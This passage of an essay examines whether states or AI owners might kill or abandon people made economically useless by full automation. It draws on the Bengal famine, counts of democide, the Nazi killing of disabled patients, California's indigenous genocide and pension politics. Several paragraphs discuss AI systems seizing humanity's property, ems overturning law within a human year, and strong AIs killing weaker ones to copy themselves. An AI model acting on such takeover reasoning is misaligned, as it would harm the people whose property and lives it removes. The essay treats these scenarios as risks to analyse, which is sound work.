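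Madhusree Mukerjee argues in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) that more ships were available and that Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians influenced the decision. His defenders point to heavy shipping losses and to his request in April 1944 for American ships to carry grain, which President Roosevelt refused. Even on Mukerjee's account, Churchill could have made the decision without wanting Bengalis dead, simply because he cared more about other uses for the ships.

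Neglect can therefore kill people without anyone deciding to kill them. In Bengal, people who could have supplied food knew that others were starving and chose, for months, to use their grain, ships and money for something else, so the deaths were not an accident of the market. The police and courts meanwhile enforced ordinary property law, so hungry people died outside shops that had rice in them.

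A different decision could also stop the deaths. Lord Wavell became viceroy, the head of British government in India, in October 1943. He visited Calcutta within days and ordered the army to carry food to the villages, using soldiers and lorries that had been in India all summer.

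## How often governments have killed their own populations

The officials who let people starve in Bengal were not trying to kill them. Governments seldom try to kill large numbers of their own people, although they have always ruled over some who cost more than they bring in, such as the very old, the chronically ill and the inhabitants of poor provinces. If rulers have held back from mass killing for reasons other than needing people's work, they might still hold back after full automation.

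### Reasons to expect restraint

Assadi, chief of staff at the automation company Mechanize, comes closest to making this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, although he asks whether AI systems, rather than governments, would kill people. He points out that societies could divide along countless lines, but most of these divisions never lead to war, and most wars don't end in extermination. When they do, he usually blames either an irrational ideology, as in the Holocaust, or a threat that one side made to deter the other and then felt it had to carry out.

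Assadi also suggests a selfish reason for restraint. Property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win the resulting war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. Filan (2026), interviewing him in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objects that a society could protect only those who are useful, so that anyone who still produced something would feel safe. Assadi replies that even a productive AI system will become obsolete one day, so a norm that "the useless ones can be liquidated" threatens everybody.

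The reply applies at least as well to people. After full automation, the owner of an AI company would contribute no more work than a former lorry driver. Both would live on legal claims, and the owner would have good reason to fear a government that killed people for being unproductive. The reply is weaker if the government has obedient machines, because robots would keep working however frightened everyone was.

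Killing people might also save too little to be worth the trouble. Econlib (2011) argues that in a productive enough economy, slight charity from the better-off would make everyone rich by current standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* estimates that after hundredfold growth, redistributing 1 per cent of wealth would keep people who have no savings as well off as they are now. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government.

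### Five counts of the dead

The largest count comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who coined the word "democide" for murder by governments. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, about 130 million of them from their own populations. The rest were mostly foreigners in conquered countries.

Rummel collected other people's estimates for each country and chose a figure between the lowest and the highest, so a few wild guesses could greatly raise his totals. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. Using evidence from the Soviet archives, the historian Timothy Snyder estimates that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million people, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Tomislav Dulić found similar exaggeration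 in Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia. Rummel's total is still useful, but only as an upper estimate.

Barbara Harff compiled a narrower list for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. It covers genocides, which target a group such as a people or religion, and politicides, which target political opponents. An episode counts only if those in power had a sustained policy of destroying the group at least in part. Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) estimates that nearly 50 such episodes since the Second World War killed between 12 and 22 million people.

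In *Assessing Risks of State-Sponsored Mass Killing* (2008), Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino instead used a numerical threshold, counting any episode in which a state's agents intentionally killed at least 1,000 non-combatants from a particular group. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, uses a similar threshold but requires the deaths to occur within a year. It now also includes killing by armed groups other than governments. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden has the lowest threshold of the three, recording "one-sided violence" whenever a government or organised group directly kills at least 25 civilians in a year.

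| Count | What it includes | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel | All murder by governments, including deaths in labour camps and some famines | 1900–1987 | 169 million deaths |
| Harff | Sustained policies to destroy a group at least in part | Since 1945 | 12–22 million deaths |
| Ulfelder and Valentino | At least 1,000 intended deaths, by a state | 1945–2006 | About 100 episodes |
| Early Warning Project | At least 1,000 intended deaths within a year, by any armed group | Since 1945 | New episodes in just over 1% of countries a year |
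| Uppsala | At least 25 direct killings in a year, by any organised group | Since 1989 | More than half of all deaths in Rwanda in 1994 |

Governments do most of this killing in short bursts. Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman analysed the Uppsala data for 1989 to 2004 and found that rebels were generally more violent towards civilians than governments were, except in the few years when a government carried out a mass killing. One or two decades without a mass killing is therefore weak evidence that a government will not carry one out later.

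The average person's risk of being killed by their own government has been low. On Rummel's figures, which include the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao, governments killed about 1 in 1,800 of the people they ruled in an average year. Harff's midpoint implies about 1 in 13,000. Over 50 years, a person's risk would be roughly 2.7 per cent at Rummel's rate and 0.4 per cent at Harff's.

### Which famines count

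Whether a count includes famine deaths can change the total by tens of millions. Rummel included the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, when Stalin's officials seized grain from starving villages in Ukraine and stopped peasants from leaving to look for food. He at first left out China's famine of 1958 to 1961 because he thought Mao's government had caused it through incompetence. In 2005 he decided that Mao had knowingly let people starve, and added 38 million deaths. Together with another 50 million for colonial rule, this raised his total for the century to 262 million.

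Harff's list of episodes starts in 1955, too late to include the Soviet famine, and it omits the Chinese famine. It does include the Sudanese government's long war in the south, where hunger killed many of the victims. Ulfelder and Valentino count deaths from starvation when a government intentionally confiscates, destroys or blocks what people need to live. Uppsala's count excludes all deaths from hunger.

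These counts mostly exclude deaths from neglect, like those in Bengal. A state could let a tenth of its population starve to death without being recorded in most of the datasets as killing anyone.

### The deadliest episodes

The next table compares deaths with the number of people each government ruled. It leaves out killings in conquered countries, such as Poland, where the German occupation killed about a sixth of the population. The figures are approximate, and several are still disputed.

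| Episode | Deaths | Population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.7 million | 7.9 million | 21% |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1969–79 | 1,000–50,000 | 300,000 | Up to 17% |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000–800,000 | 7 million | 7–11% |
| Ottoman Empire, 1915–16 | 600,000–1.5 million | 20 million | 3–7% |
| Croatia, 1941–45 | 380,000 | 6.3 million | 6% |
| Burundi, 1972 | 100,000–200,000 | 3.5 million | 3–6% |
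| China, famine of 1958–61 | 15–45 million | 650 million | 2–7% |
| Soviet Union, famine of 1932–33 | 5.5–8.7 million | 160 million | 3–5% |

In most of these cases the government attacked one group. Rwanda's government and its militias killed about three-quarters of the Tutsi minority, along with Hutu who opposed them. The Ottoman government destroyed most of its Armenian population, and Croatia's fascist government killed mainly Serbs, Jews and Roma. Nazi Germany killed well under 1 per cent of the people who lived in Germany itself, but national averages like this understate the danger to the targeted groups and overstate it for many of their neighbours.

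Cambodia's government under the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, came closest to turning on its whole population. The Khmer Rouge captured the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and forced about 2 million people out within days. They abolished money, markets and private property, and put nearly everyone to work growing rice and digging canals. They took much of the harvest from villages where people were starving. They also killed former soldiers and officials, then many teachers and people from minorities, and eventually thousands of their own members.

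The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that 1.67 million of Cambodia's 7.89 million people, or 21 per cent, died under the Khmer Rouge. The regime lasted about three years and nine months, so roughly 6 per cent of those still alive died each year. Execution probably accounts for about half the deaths, and hunger, overwork and disease for most of the rest. Counting only direct killings would therefore put the toll nearer a tenth of the population.

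Kiernan also estimated death rates for different groups. The regime divided people into "new people", mostly from the towns, and "base people" from the countryside it already controlled. About 29 per cent of the new people died, compared with 16 per cent of the base people. Half of the ethnic Chinese died, as did over a third of the Muslim Cham minority and nearly all the Vietnamese who had stayed.

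The Khmer Rouge badly needed workers, because it had almost no machinery and wanted to triple the rice harvest. Yet its officials told townspeople, whom they called "new people", that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. The regime treated them as expendable because it regarded them as enemies, not because it had no use for their labor. The peasants it praised also died in huge numbers.

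### From a yearly risk to a long-run one

A small yearly risk can become a large one over a lifetime. If a country has a probability p of a new mass killing each year, the probability of at least one in t years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^t

At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one mass killing in 50 years is about 40 per cent, because the chance of none is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent.

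| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that every country faces the same risk, which is false. Suppose a fifth of countries have a yearly risk of 4 per cent and the rest have 0.25 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but only about 27 per cent of countries would have a mass killing over 50 years, because most of the killings would happen in the high-risk fifth. Each of the safer countries would have a 12 per cent chance of a mass killing in that time.

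Even that overstates the danger to most people, because an episode counts if it kills 1,000 people, which is 1 person in 50,000 in a country of 50 million. Since 1900, only about half a dozen governments have killed roughly 5 per cent or more of their populations, in about 13,000 country-years. That gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, or between 2 and 3 per cent over 50 years. The 50-year risk would be alarming in an aircraft or a nuclear power station, but it is far from the universal destruction that some writers on AI predict.

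Crises raise the risk sharply. Harff examined 126 civil wars and government collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 and found that 35, more than one in four, led to genocide or politicide. If AI destroyed most people's livelihoods within a few years, these countries might be a better guide to the risk than peaceful ones.

### Why governments kill

Harff compared those 35 crises with the other 91. The risk was higher after especially severe upheaval, in countries with an earlier genocide, and where the rulers had an ideology that excluded some group. It was also higher in autocracies, in countries where an ethnic minority held power, and in countries that traded little. Her model classified about 74 per cent of the crises correctly. None of the six factors measures whether the victims could do useful work.

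Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 in "Draining the Sea" (2004). Governments were much more likely to commit mass killings when they faced guerrillas, particularly if the guerrillas had strong civilian support or seriously threatened the regime. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so an army that can't find the fighters may attack the villages.

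Governments sometimes target people for their abilities. In Burundi in 1972, after a Hutu uprising, the Tutsi-led army killed Hutu teachers, officials and students because it feared that educated Hutu would lead the next revolt. The country could hardly replace many of them, and a government that wanted productive subjects would have spared them. A population left without work by AI would include many millions of educated people.

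However, one study finds that the value of people's work makes a difference. In *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), the economists Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner model two groups that have to share a country's income from natural resources. Suppose 20 people share oil income of 100, so each receives 5. If ten of them killed the other ten, the killers would gain 50. If the victims' work had also brought the killers 80, they would lose 30 overall. If that work had been worth nothing to the killers, they would keep the 50, minus the cost of the killing.

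The model therefore predicts more mass killing where resource income is high and labour is unproductive, and this pattern appears in the study's data both across countries and across ethnic groups. Poor countries are also more likely to have civil wars and weak courts, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the low value of labour itself. The Gulf states have had vast resource income and many citizens whose work they could do without, but they paid those citizens. The study is still the best statistical evidence that people could be in more danger if they become economically useless.

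### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany came closest to killing people because it considered them useless. In a 1920 book, the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had called for the destruction of "life unworthy of life", and Hoche described long-term patients as ballast. In a 1930s school textbook, pupils had to calculate how many houses, at 15,000 Reichsmarks each, the state could have built for the 6 million that an asylum cost to build (400).

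In October 1939, Hitler signed a note allowing doctors to give incurable patients a "mercy death", and backdated it to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. Officials in Berlin then sent asylums a form for every long-term patient, asking about the diagnosis, the length of stay, and what work the patient could do. Medical assessors decided from these forms whom to kill, usually without meeting the patients. Buses took those selected to one of six killing centres, where staff gassed 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941. More than 10,000 of them died at Grafeneck in less than a year.

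An official calculated how much money these deaths would save, and American soldiers found the calculation after the war. The estimate was about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or 1,260 a year for each person killed. The yearly saving was about a thousandth of Germany's national income.

Historians disagree about how much such savings mattered. According to JewishGen, a site about Jewish family history, some scholars think the need to free hospital beds, staff and supplies was an excuse, and that racism based on eugenics was the overwhelming motive. Other evidence suggests that economics did matter. Gerrit Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and their colleagues analysed about 3,000 surviving files on the victims and found that patients who did useful work in an asylum were much more likely to be spared, although Jewish patients were killed whether or not they could work.

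The two explanations are largely compatible. A patient's ability to work helped decide who died, but it can't explain why Germany killed its patients while other countries at war, with equally expensive asylums, did not. A government also needed to believe that some lives had no value. During the First World War, when there was no killing programme, German authorities had let asylum rations fall so low that some 70,000 more patients died than in peacetime, about as many as the later programme killed.

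The killing became public knowledge, and on 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen preached against it. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, no one would be safe in old age, and disabled soldiers would be in danger when they came home. This is Assadi's argument about who might be next, and it had some effect. Hitler stopped the gassing three weeks later, when he was fighting the Soviet Union and wanted to avoid unrest among soldiers' families. But doctors and nurses went on killing patients more quietly, by starvation and overdose, until 1945. In all, roughly 200,000 people were killed in Germany and its annexed territories, most of them after the protest.

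### California's indigenous peoples

A government or its supporters may want to remove people to take their land, which is a different motive from saving money on asylums. California's indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in 1846, when the United States conquered the territory, to about 30,000 in 1873. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, state militias and the US Army directly killed between 9,492 and 16,094 indigenous Californians. Disease, hunger and forced removal account for most of the other deaths.

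The discovery of gold in 1848 was the immediate cause of the killing of California's indigenous people. The non-indigenous population grew from about 14,000 to 380,000 in twelve years. Miners took over the rivers and drove away the fish, while farmers fenced off land where indigenous people had hunted and gathered acorns. When hungry people killed cattle, settlers attacked their villages. In 1851 the governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature to expect a "war of extermination" until the Indians had disappeared. The state paid for militia expeditions, and Congress later repaid much of the money.

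Federal officials negotiated 18 treaties that would have reserved about 7.5 million acres for the survivors. The Senate rejected all of them in 1852, after California's politicians objected that the land was too valuable. The government that paid for the killing was one of the most democratic in the world at the time for white men, but Indigenous people had no vote, and California law barred them from testifying against a white person in court.

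The demand for labour gave some indigenous people in California limited protection from being killed, but it also made them more likely to end up in something close to slavery. In *Indian Survival on the California Frontier* (1988), Albert Hurtado describes ranchers in the Central Valley who relied on indigenous workers and so had a reason to keep them alive. Few people had that reason in the mining districts, which were full of immigrants. A state law of 1850 allowed settlers to force indigenous people to work, and kidnappers in the north killed parents to sell their children.

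The totals above exclude these deaths, and most killing by settlers in the Americas and Australia, because every count starts in 1900 or later. A rate for the twentieth century therefore leaves out many of the cases in which one group wanted another's land and had little use for its labour.

Assadi thinks the removal of the Cherokees from the south-eastern United States in the 1830s was a serious mistake. By breaking treaties with people who had already taken up modern farming, President Andrew Jackson made other tribes less willing to trust American promises and prolonged the wars that followed. Assadi accepts that the colonists' seizure of Tasmania may have been rational for them, since the Tasmanians were very weak and had no central authority that could make a deal. He concludes that mass expropriation is most likely when a far more powerful society suddenly meets another with which it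 shares no legal system.

California is a difficult case for his theory that people stop investing when they fear being next. Settlers kept investing while their neighbours destroyed indigenous villages. They felt safe because the victims were chosen by race, and they built one of the richest economies in the world. If the division were between people who own AI and people who own nothing, the owners would be less secure, because they could lose their fortunes or their children could squander them. But they might still feel safe for long enough to keep investing while people who own nothing were killed.

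In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) regards the destruction of indigenous societies as the closest precedent for the worst that AI could do. He stresses that colonial governments took away land and children and suppressed religion, hunting and self-government, so that many people could neither keep their old way of life nor join the new economy. He thinks AI could do something similar if young people stopped learning skills that machines already had, but he presents this as an unlikely extreme.

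### Rulers who need nobody

All of these governments needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limited even the worst of them, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. History only partly supports this argument. The Khmer Rouge fell within four years, but because Vietnam invaded. Stalin's government starved the peasants who grew its food and lasted for decades afterwards, and the party that ruled China during its famine is still in power.

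A better example of dependence saving lives is the German army's treatment of Soviet prisoners. The German authorities planned to feed their troops from the occupied east and expected tens of millions of people there to starve. Of the 3.3 million Soviet soldiers they captured in 1941, about 2 million were dead by February 1942. By then Germany was short of workers and had begun putting prisoners to work in mines and factories. Conditions remained terrible, but about two-thirds of those still alive, or captured later, survived the war. Germany would not have had this reason to feed them if robots could have done their work.

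*Populectomy.ai*, an essay that predicts mass killing by the few people who control AI, argues that large-scale killing has always required many willing helpers, who don't want to die themselves, so cooperation has usually been the better choice. The Rwandan genocide fits this argument well, since about 200,000 people took part. At Treblinka, though, about 30 Germans and 100 guards murdered more than 800,000 Jews in little over a year. They relied on police and railway workers elsewhere to deliver the victims, but few of these helpers refused. When the commander of one German police battalion offered to excuse men from shooting Jewish villagers in July 1942, only about a dozen out of nearly 500 immediately accepted.

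Rulers have found enough people to carry out the killing, so their need for helpers has been a weaker safeguard than the essay suggests. It has still mattered at times, as when soldiers in Petrograd changed sides in 1917. AI soldiers and police could remove this safeguard entirely. But they could also be harder to misuse than people if their makers built them to refuse unlawful orders and a court or parliament could check that they did.

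*Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* draws the most extreme conclusion, that automation would force states to kill their own populations even if none of them hated anyone. It argues that such killing has always weakened a state by reducing its labour, and that automation would reverse this. A state that killed its population could redirect everything it had spent on people to weapons and factories, and become many times stronger than a rival that didn't. Every other state would have to do the same or be overrun.

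That "many times" is where the argument fails. A state that wants more weapons doesn't have to kill anybody to get them. In 1943 Britain devoted more than half of its national income to the war, and rationing kept its people fed. The money a state could save by killing people is at most the cost of keeping them alive, which becomes a tiny share of output as the economy grows, unless necessities become much more expensive. Abandoning people would free the same money without the effort and risk of killing them, so the choice between the two depends on other things:

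extra gain from killing = value of the land they occupy + cost of controlling them − cost of killing them

For most of history, governments that killed their own people have run a large risk of revenge, revolt, foreign intervention and the disgust of their own supporters. AI could make that risk much smaller. It could also make people easier to control, which would weaken fear, the motive that researchers find most often. A government that could stop any uprising with a few drones would have little reason to massacre villagers who sympathised with rebels. The main motive left would then be taking land, and that motive would be stronger if AI companies wanted the places where people lived.

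One reply to *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* says that inertia alone makes states unlikely to kill their own people for their resources, and that nuclear weapons would let a state with fewer drones deter one with more. It still predicts that states will be reluctant to spend resources on human welfare that could go to weapons and supercomputers. This reluctance seems more likely than killing, though "inertia" is a vague name for laws, habits and loyalties that could weaken over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly predicts that existing democracies will last at least a while after AI labour becomes cheap.

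The most dangerous period may come before automation is complete. A government might by then need few workers, which would remove one reason to keep people alive, but still fear crowds of people who had recently lost their incomes. Its machines might be good enough to attack a crowd but not to control one peacefully, and fear is the usual reason governments kill their own people. A rich democracy would enter that period with voters who could still change the government, which Harff's results suggest is a real advantage, provided that it didn't first take the vote away from people who had no work.

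## Why retired people are still supported

Most retired people no longer produce anything for sale, yet rich states spend more on them than on almost any other group. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* puts public pensions at 8.8 per cent of GDP on average across 32 mostly rich countries in 2023–24, ranging from 1.7 per cent in South Korea to 15.5 per cent in Italy. Public pensions take about 21 per cent of government spending in the countries covered by the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. If states supported only the people they needed, as a simple version of step 4 implies, this spending should have ended long ago.

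### What older people live on

The average income of people over 65 in OECD countries is 87 per cent of the average for the whole population. According to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*, 56 per cent of this income comes from public transfers, 27 per cent from work, about 10 per cent from capital and 7 per cent from occupational schemes. Younger relatives in the same household earn some of the income from work.

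Many more retired people would be poor without public support. The table shows the share of Americans aged 65 and over in poverty. The first two rows come from *2024 Older Adults' Poverty Rates in Historical Perspective* (Vinh, Wimer and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Social Security Lifts More People Above the Poverty Line Than Any Other Program*, by the think tank CBPP, which uses a different poverty line and leaves only Social Security, the public pension, out of people's income.

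| Payments counted | Poverty without them | Poverty with them |
|---|---|---|
| All taxes and transfers, 1967 | 62.3% | 37.6% |
| All taxes and transfers, 2024 | 47.4% | 14.9% |
| Social Security only, 2023 | 37.3% | 10.1% |

The middle column overstates how many would be poor if the payments had never existed, because people would have saved more, retired later or moved in with their children. Surveys also miss a lot of private pension income. Two Census Bureau researchers checked survey answers for 2012 against official records and found that Social Security lifted about 10 million older people out of poverty, a third fewer than the usual estimate. That was still about three in ten.

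Governments kept up this support as the number of retired people grew. According to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*, OECD countries had 22 people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000 and 33 in 2025. Older people's incomes still rose by about 5 percentage points relative to the average.

Pensions look likely to become less generous over the next 25 years. The OECD expects there to be 52 older people for every 100 of working age by 2050, but pension spending to rise only to 10 per cent of GDP. Spending per older person would then fall by about 28 per cent relative to output per person of working age. Later retirement accounts for some of this, but many governments have also passed laws under which pensions will fall behind wages, which can greatly reduce support without any announcement that it has ended.

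### Could the whole species retire?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people could live among far more capable machines much as retired people live among workers. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares this future to choosing a foreign country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer there, so it matters little to them whether the inhabitants share their values. Retirees want low prices, people they like and a law that stops others from robbing them. Hanson argues that if the machines applied the same law to people as to themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

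*Seek Peace, Not Values* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's worry that a machine society that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence would not keep humans in the long run. Hanson calls this an unhealthy obsession with foreigners' values. In *Retiring Humans*, he complains that many people think only empathy stops the rest of us from killing retired people or invading Mexico to take their property. He thinks there are also economic reasons not to, mainly Assadi's point that doing so would make every other owner wonder who was next.

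*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a rule that leaves this reason out. At first glance, a powerful group should seize someone's property whenever

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the owner would produce

Contrary to this rule, retired people can keep their property despite producing almost nothing, because seizing it could make other owners' property less valuable. Suppose all the property in an economy is worth 1,000, and people who don't work own 10 of it. Everyone else would gain at most 10 by taking it. They would lose more than that if the seizure frightened them enough to reduce the value of their own 990 by a little over 1 per cent. If people who don't work owned a smaller share, a smaller fall in value would be enough to outweigh the gain.

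Hanson develops the idea in *The Age of Em*, a book about a world in which the first cheap human-level AI consists of "ems", computer copies of human brains. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans would quickly have to retire but that collectively they would be rich and rapidly getting richer. But humans could be rich collectively while those who own nothing get none of the wealth, which is the problem in step 5. Property law would keep these people away from it, as it kept hungry people out of Bengal's rice shops. Hanson partly recognises this, since he recommends making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance.

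Today's retired people are also an odd model for his argument. They get more than half their income from the state and only about a tenth from capital, although many own their homes. Their comfort therefore shows mainly that governments will keep taxing workers to support the old, rather than that owners will respect one another's property.

### How long machines would respect property

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, in an exchange on Econlib, objects that ems would have far too many chances to change their minds. A typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so many generations of ems would pass in one human year. If each had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, Caplan puts the chance of a seizure at around 40 per cent per human year. That is the result for about 100 generations:

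1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

If the chance were 0.05 per cent per generation, the risk would be only about 5 per cent a year, so the conclusion depends heavily on a figure Caplan chose for illustration. He also moves from saying that ems might seize people's property to saying that they would probably wipe people out within a year, which the calculation doesn't show.

Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what would follow the year or two that the age of ems might last. This concedes a good deal, because a retirement of 20 years would seem to ems like 20,000 years, longer than people have farmed. The same worry applies less strongly to any society that AI makes change faster, because the law would have to survive more upheavals during each person's lifetime.

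A reader of *Retiring Humans* raised a different objection, that robots could coordinate around the obvious difference between themselves and humans, so no machine would fear that it was next. In the example, the other 990 would keep its value and the machines would gain 10. California's settlers chose their victims by race, and seem to have felt safe for the same reason.

Assadi's main answer is that machines would become obsolete too. In his interview with Filan, he adds that weaker AI systems might refuse to work for the same wages after a seizure of property, which would hurt even the strongest ones to some degree. Filan points out that the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an advantage no human conqueror has had. Assadi also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output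 fell by 80 per cent. This happened even though they had singled out a class of owners, but a civil war was destroying the economy at the same time.

Assadi doesn't want to rely much on the comparison with retired people, because humans have special norms about the old. These norms are a bigger problem for Hanson, whose comparison works only if they have little effect.

Owning property might give AI systems a stronger interest in the law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides could gain more from trade. But Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to want human workers, for example to maintain data centres. Under full automation, that reason for peace would disappear, and people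 would have to rely on AIs' concern for property in general.

### Why voters keep paying

Retired people vote at high rates. The Census Bureau reports that 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 US presidential election, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security helped make older Americans the most politically active age group by giving them an income to defend and the means to do so. The effect was strongest among those with low incomes.

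But votes can't be the whole explanation. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004) that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and age structures.

People who had never worked could vote too, and after full automation they might be a majority. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, nonetheless claims that people whose work nobody wants would depend on the kindness of those who own the machines. A commenter replies that states collect taxes by force and that voters would still control the state, at least formally. He adds that owners depend on the state too, since their wealth consists mostly of legal titles that police and courts enforce. The essay's author answers that these institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, until the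 powerful noticed that they could ignore everyone else.

Pensions are some evidence for the commenter's view, because they have lasted for generations. But retired people have always lived alongside workers, soldiers and officials who wanted the payments to continue. Many of those workers expected to need a pension themselves, and the economist Edgar Browning showed in 1975 why this leads middle-aged voters to side with the old. In a simplified version that ignores interest and wage growth, with three workers for each pensioner, roughly today's ratio, an extra $1,000 a year from every worker gives every pensioner an extra $3,000. By 2050, with about 1.9 people of working age for each older person, it would give them $1,900.

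| Age now | Extra paid in before 65 | Received over 20 years at today's ratio | Received over 20 years at the 2050 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $45,000 | $60,000 | $38,000 |
| 45 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $38,000 |
| 65 | 0 | $60,000 | $38,000 |

Even at the 2050 ratio, a bigger pension benefits the 45-year-old and hurts only the 20-year-old. The owner of an AI company has no comparable reason to support a 30-year-old who has never worked, because he doesn't expect to end up in that position. An accountant who thinks AI will take her job in five years does have such a reason. For a time, workers like her might vote for generous support for those already replaced, much as the middle-aged now vote for pensions.

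Pensions also save workers from having to support their own parents. Families help younger people too, but only if somebody in the family has money. In South Africa, where about a third of the labour force is unemployed, Stephan Klasen and Ingrid Woolard's *Surviving Unemployment Without State Support* (2009) found that many jobless people stayed with or moved in with relatives who had a wage or a pension. In 2025 the state paid poor older people about 2,300 rand a month and poor adults without work 370 rand. Families were supporting people who might never have had a job, partly with money the state gave only to the old.

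Many pensioners feel that they are getting back what they paid in. President Franklin Roosevelt deliberately encouraged this feeling by funding Social Security from workers' pay, so that later politicians would find the programme hard to abolish. People can feel this way even when their contributions don't cover their pensions. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly Social Security cheque in 1940, had paid $24.75 in tax and collected almost $23,000 before she died aged 100. In Italy, contributions leave at least a quarter of public pension spending uncovered, according to an OECD report quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore.

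Some countries pay pensions to old people who never contributed. New Zealand's public pension depends on years of residence, not work. In Finland, 6 per cent of retired people receive only the national pension and no earnings-based pension. SGI's *To what extent does the current pension policy approach prevent poverty among senior citizens?* reports that Finland's guaranteed minimum pension is clearly higher than its flat-rate unemployment benefit. So a 70-year-old Finn with no work record can have a higher guaranteed income than an unemployed 40-year-old who has paid taxes for years. Voters apparently care about age as well as contributions, but support based on age would do little for someone who is 30 when AI replaces their work.

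The law protects pensions less than it protects houses or shares. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that a man who had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years had no property right to his pension. The government had deported him for his past membership in the Communist Party, and the Court let it stop paying him. Germany's constitutional court does treat pensions earned through contributions as property, though parliament can still change them. Neither rule would help a person who had never contributed. He would need a legal right to payments as a citizen, or shares that he owned.

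### People of working age without jobs

Workers displaced by AI are more like the long-term unemployed than like pensioners, and states treat the long-term unemployed much worse. For example, British governments changed the two groups' weekly payments very differently in the decade after the financial crisis.

| | April 2010 | April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic state pension | £97.65 | £129.20 | +32% |
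| Jobseeker's allowance, aged 25 and over | £65.45 | £73.10 | +12% |

Prices rose by about 20 per cent over those nine years, so pensioners gained and unemployed people lost. Germany made a similar choice. Until the end of 2004, a long-term unemployed person could draw 53 per cent of former take-home pay, or 57 per cent with children, with no fixed time limit. The government then replaced this with a flat €345 a month in western Germany, plus housing costs. In 2009 parliament passed a law to stop pensions from falling even if wages fell.

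People's usefulness to the economy does not explain this contrast well. An unemployed person of 40 may well work again, and most children will work one day. Yet 15.5 per cent of American children were poor in 2023, compared with 10.1 per cent of people over 65. If states supported people according to how much their labour was needed, we would expect children to have the lower poverty rate.

Public sympathy is a better explanation for why retired people are still supported. Wim van Oorschot, in *Making the Difference in Social Europe* (2006), used surveys from 23 countries and found that Europeans consistently considered old people the most deserving of help, followed by sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, and then immigrants. People tend to blame the unemployed for their situation, but nobody can avoid growing old. Mass automation could soften this judgement of the unemployed,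 since it would be hard to call someone lazy when there were no jobs.

Unemployed people also have less political influence. In US census surveys, their turnout is usually about 10 percentage points lower than that of people with jobs, partly because they are younger and less educated. They might not become more active if there were more of them. In the early 1930s, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where about three-quarters of families had no work after the textile factory closed. Despite having plenty of free time, the villagers borrowed only about half as many library books as before, and many gave up newspapers and political activities. But they were very poor, and Campbell's findings suggest that people with a secure payment to defend might behave more like pensioners.

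### Pensions lost in Russia and Greece

Even old people's support can fail. When Russia freed most prices in January 1992, they rose about 26-fold within the year. Savings in the state bank lost almost all their value, and pensions lagged far behind prices. In 1996 the government, which was struggling to collect taxes, left many pensioners unpaid for months. *The Health Implications of Social Security Failure* (Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter, 2004) found that poverty roughly doubled among the unpaid pensioners, who ate less and bought less medicine, and that the men were about 5 per cent more likely to die in the next two years.

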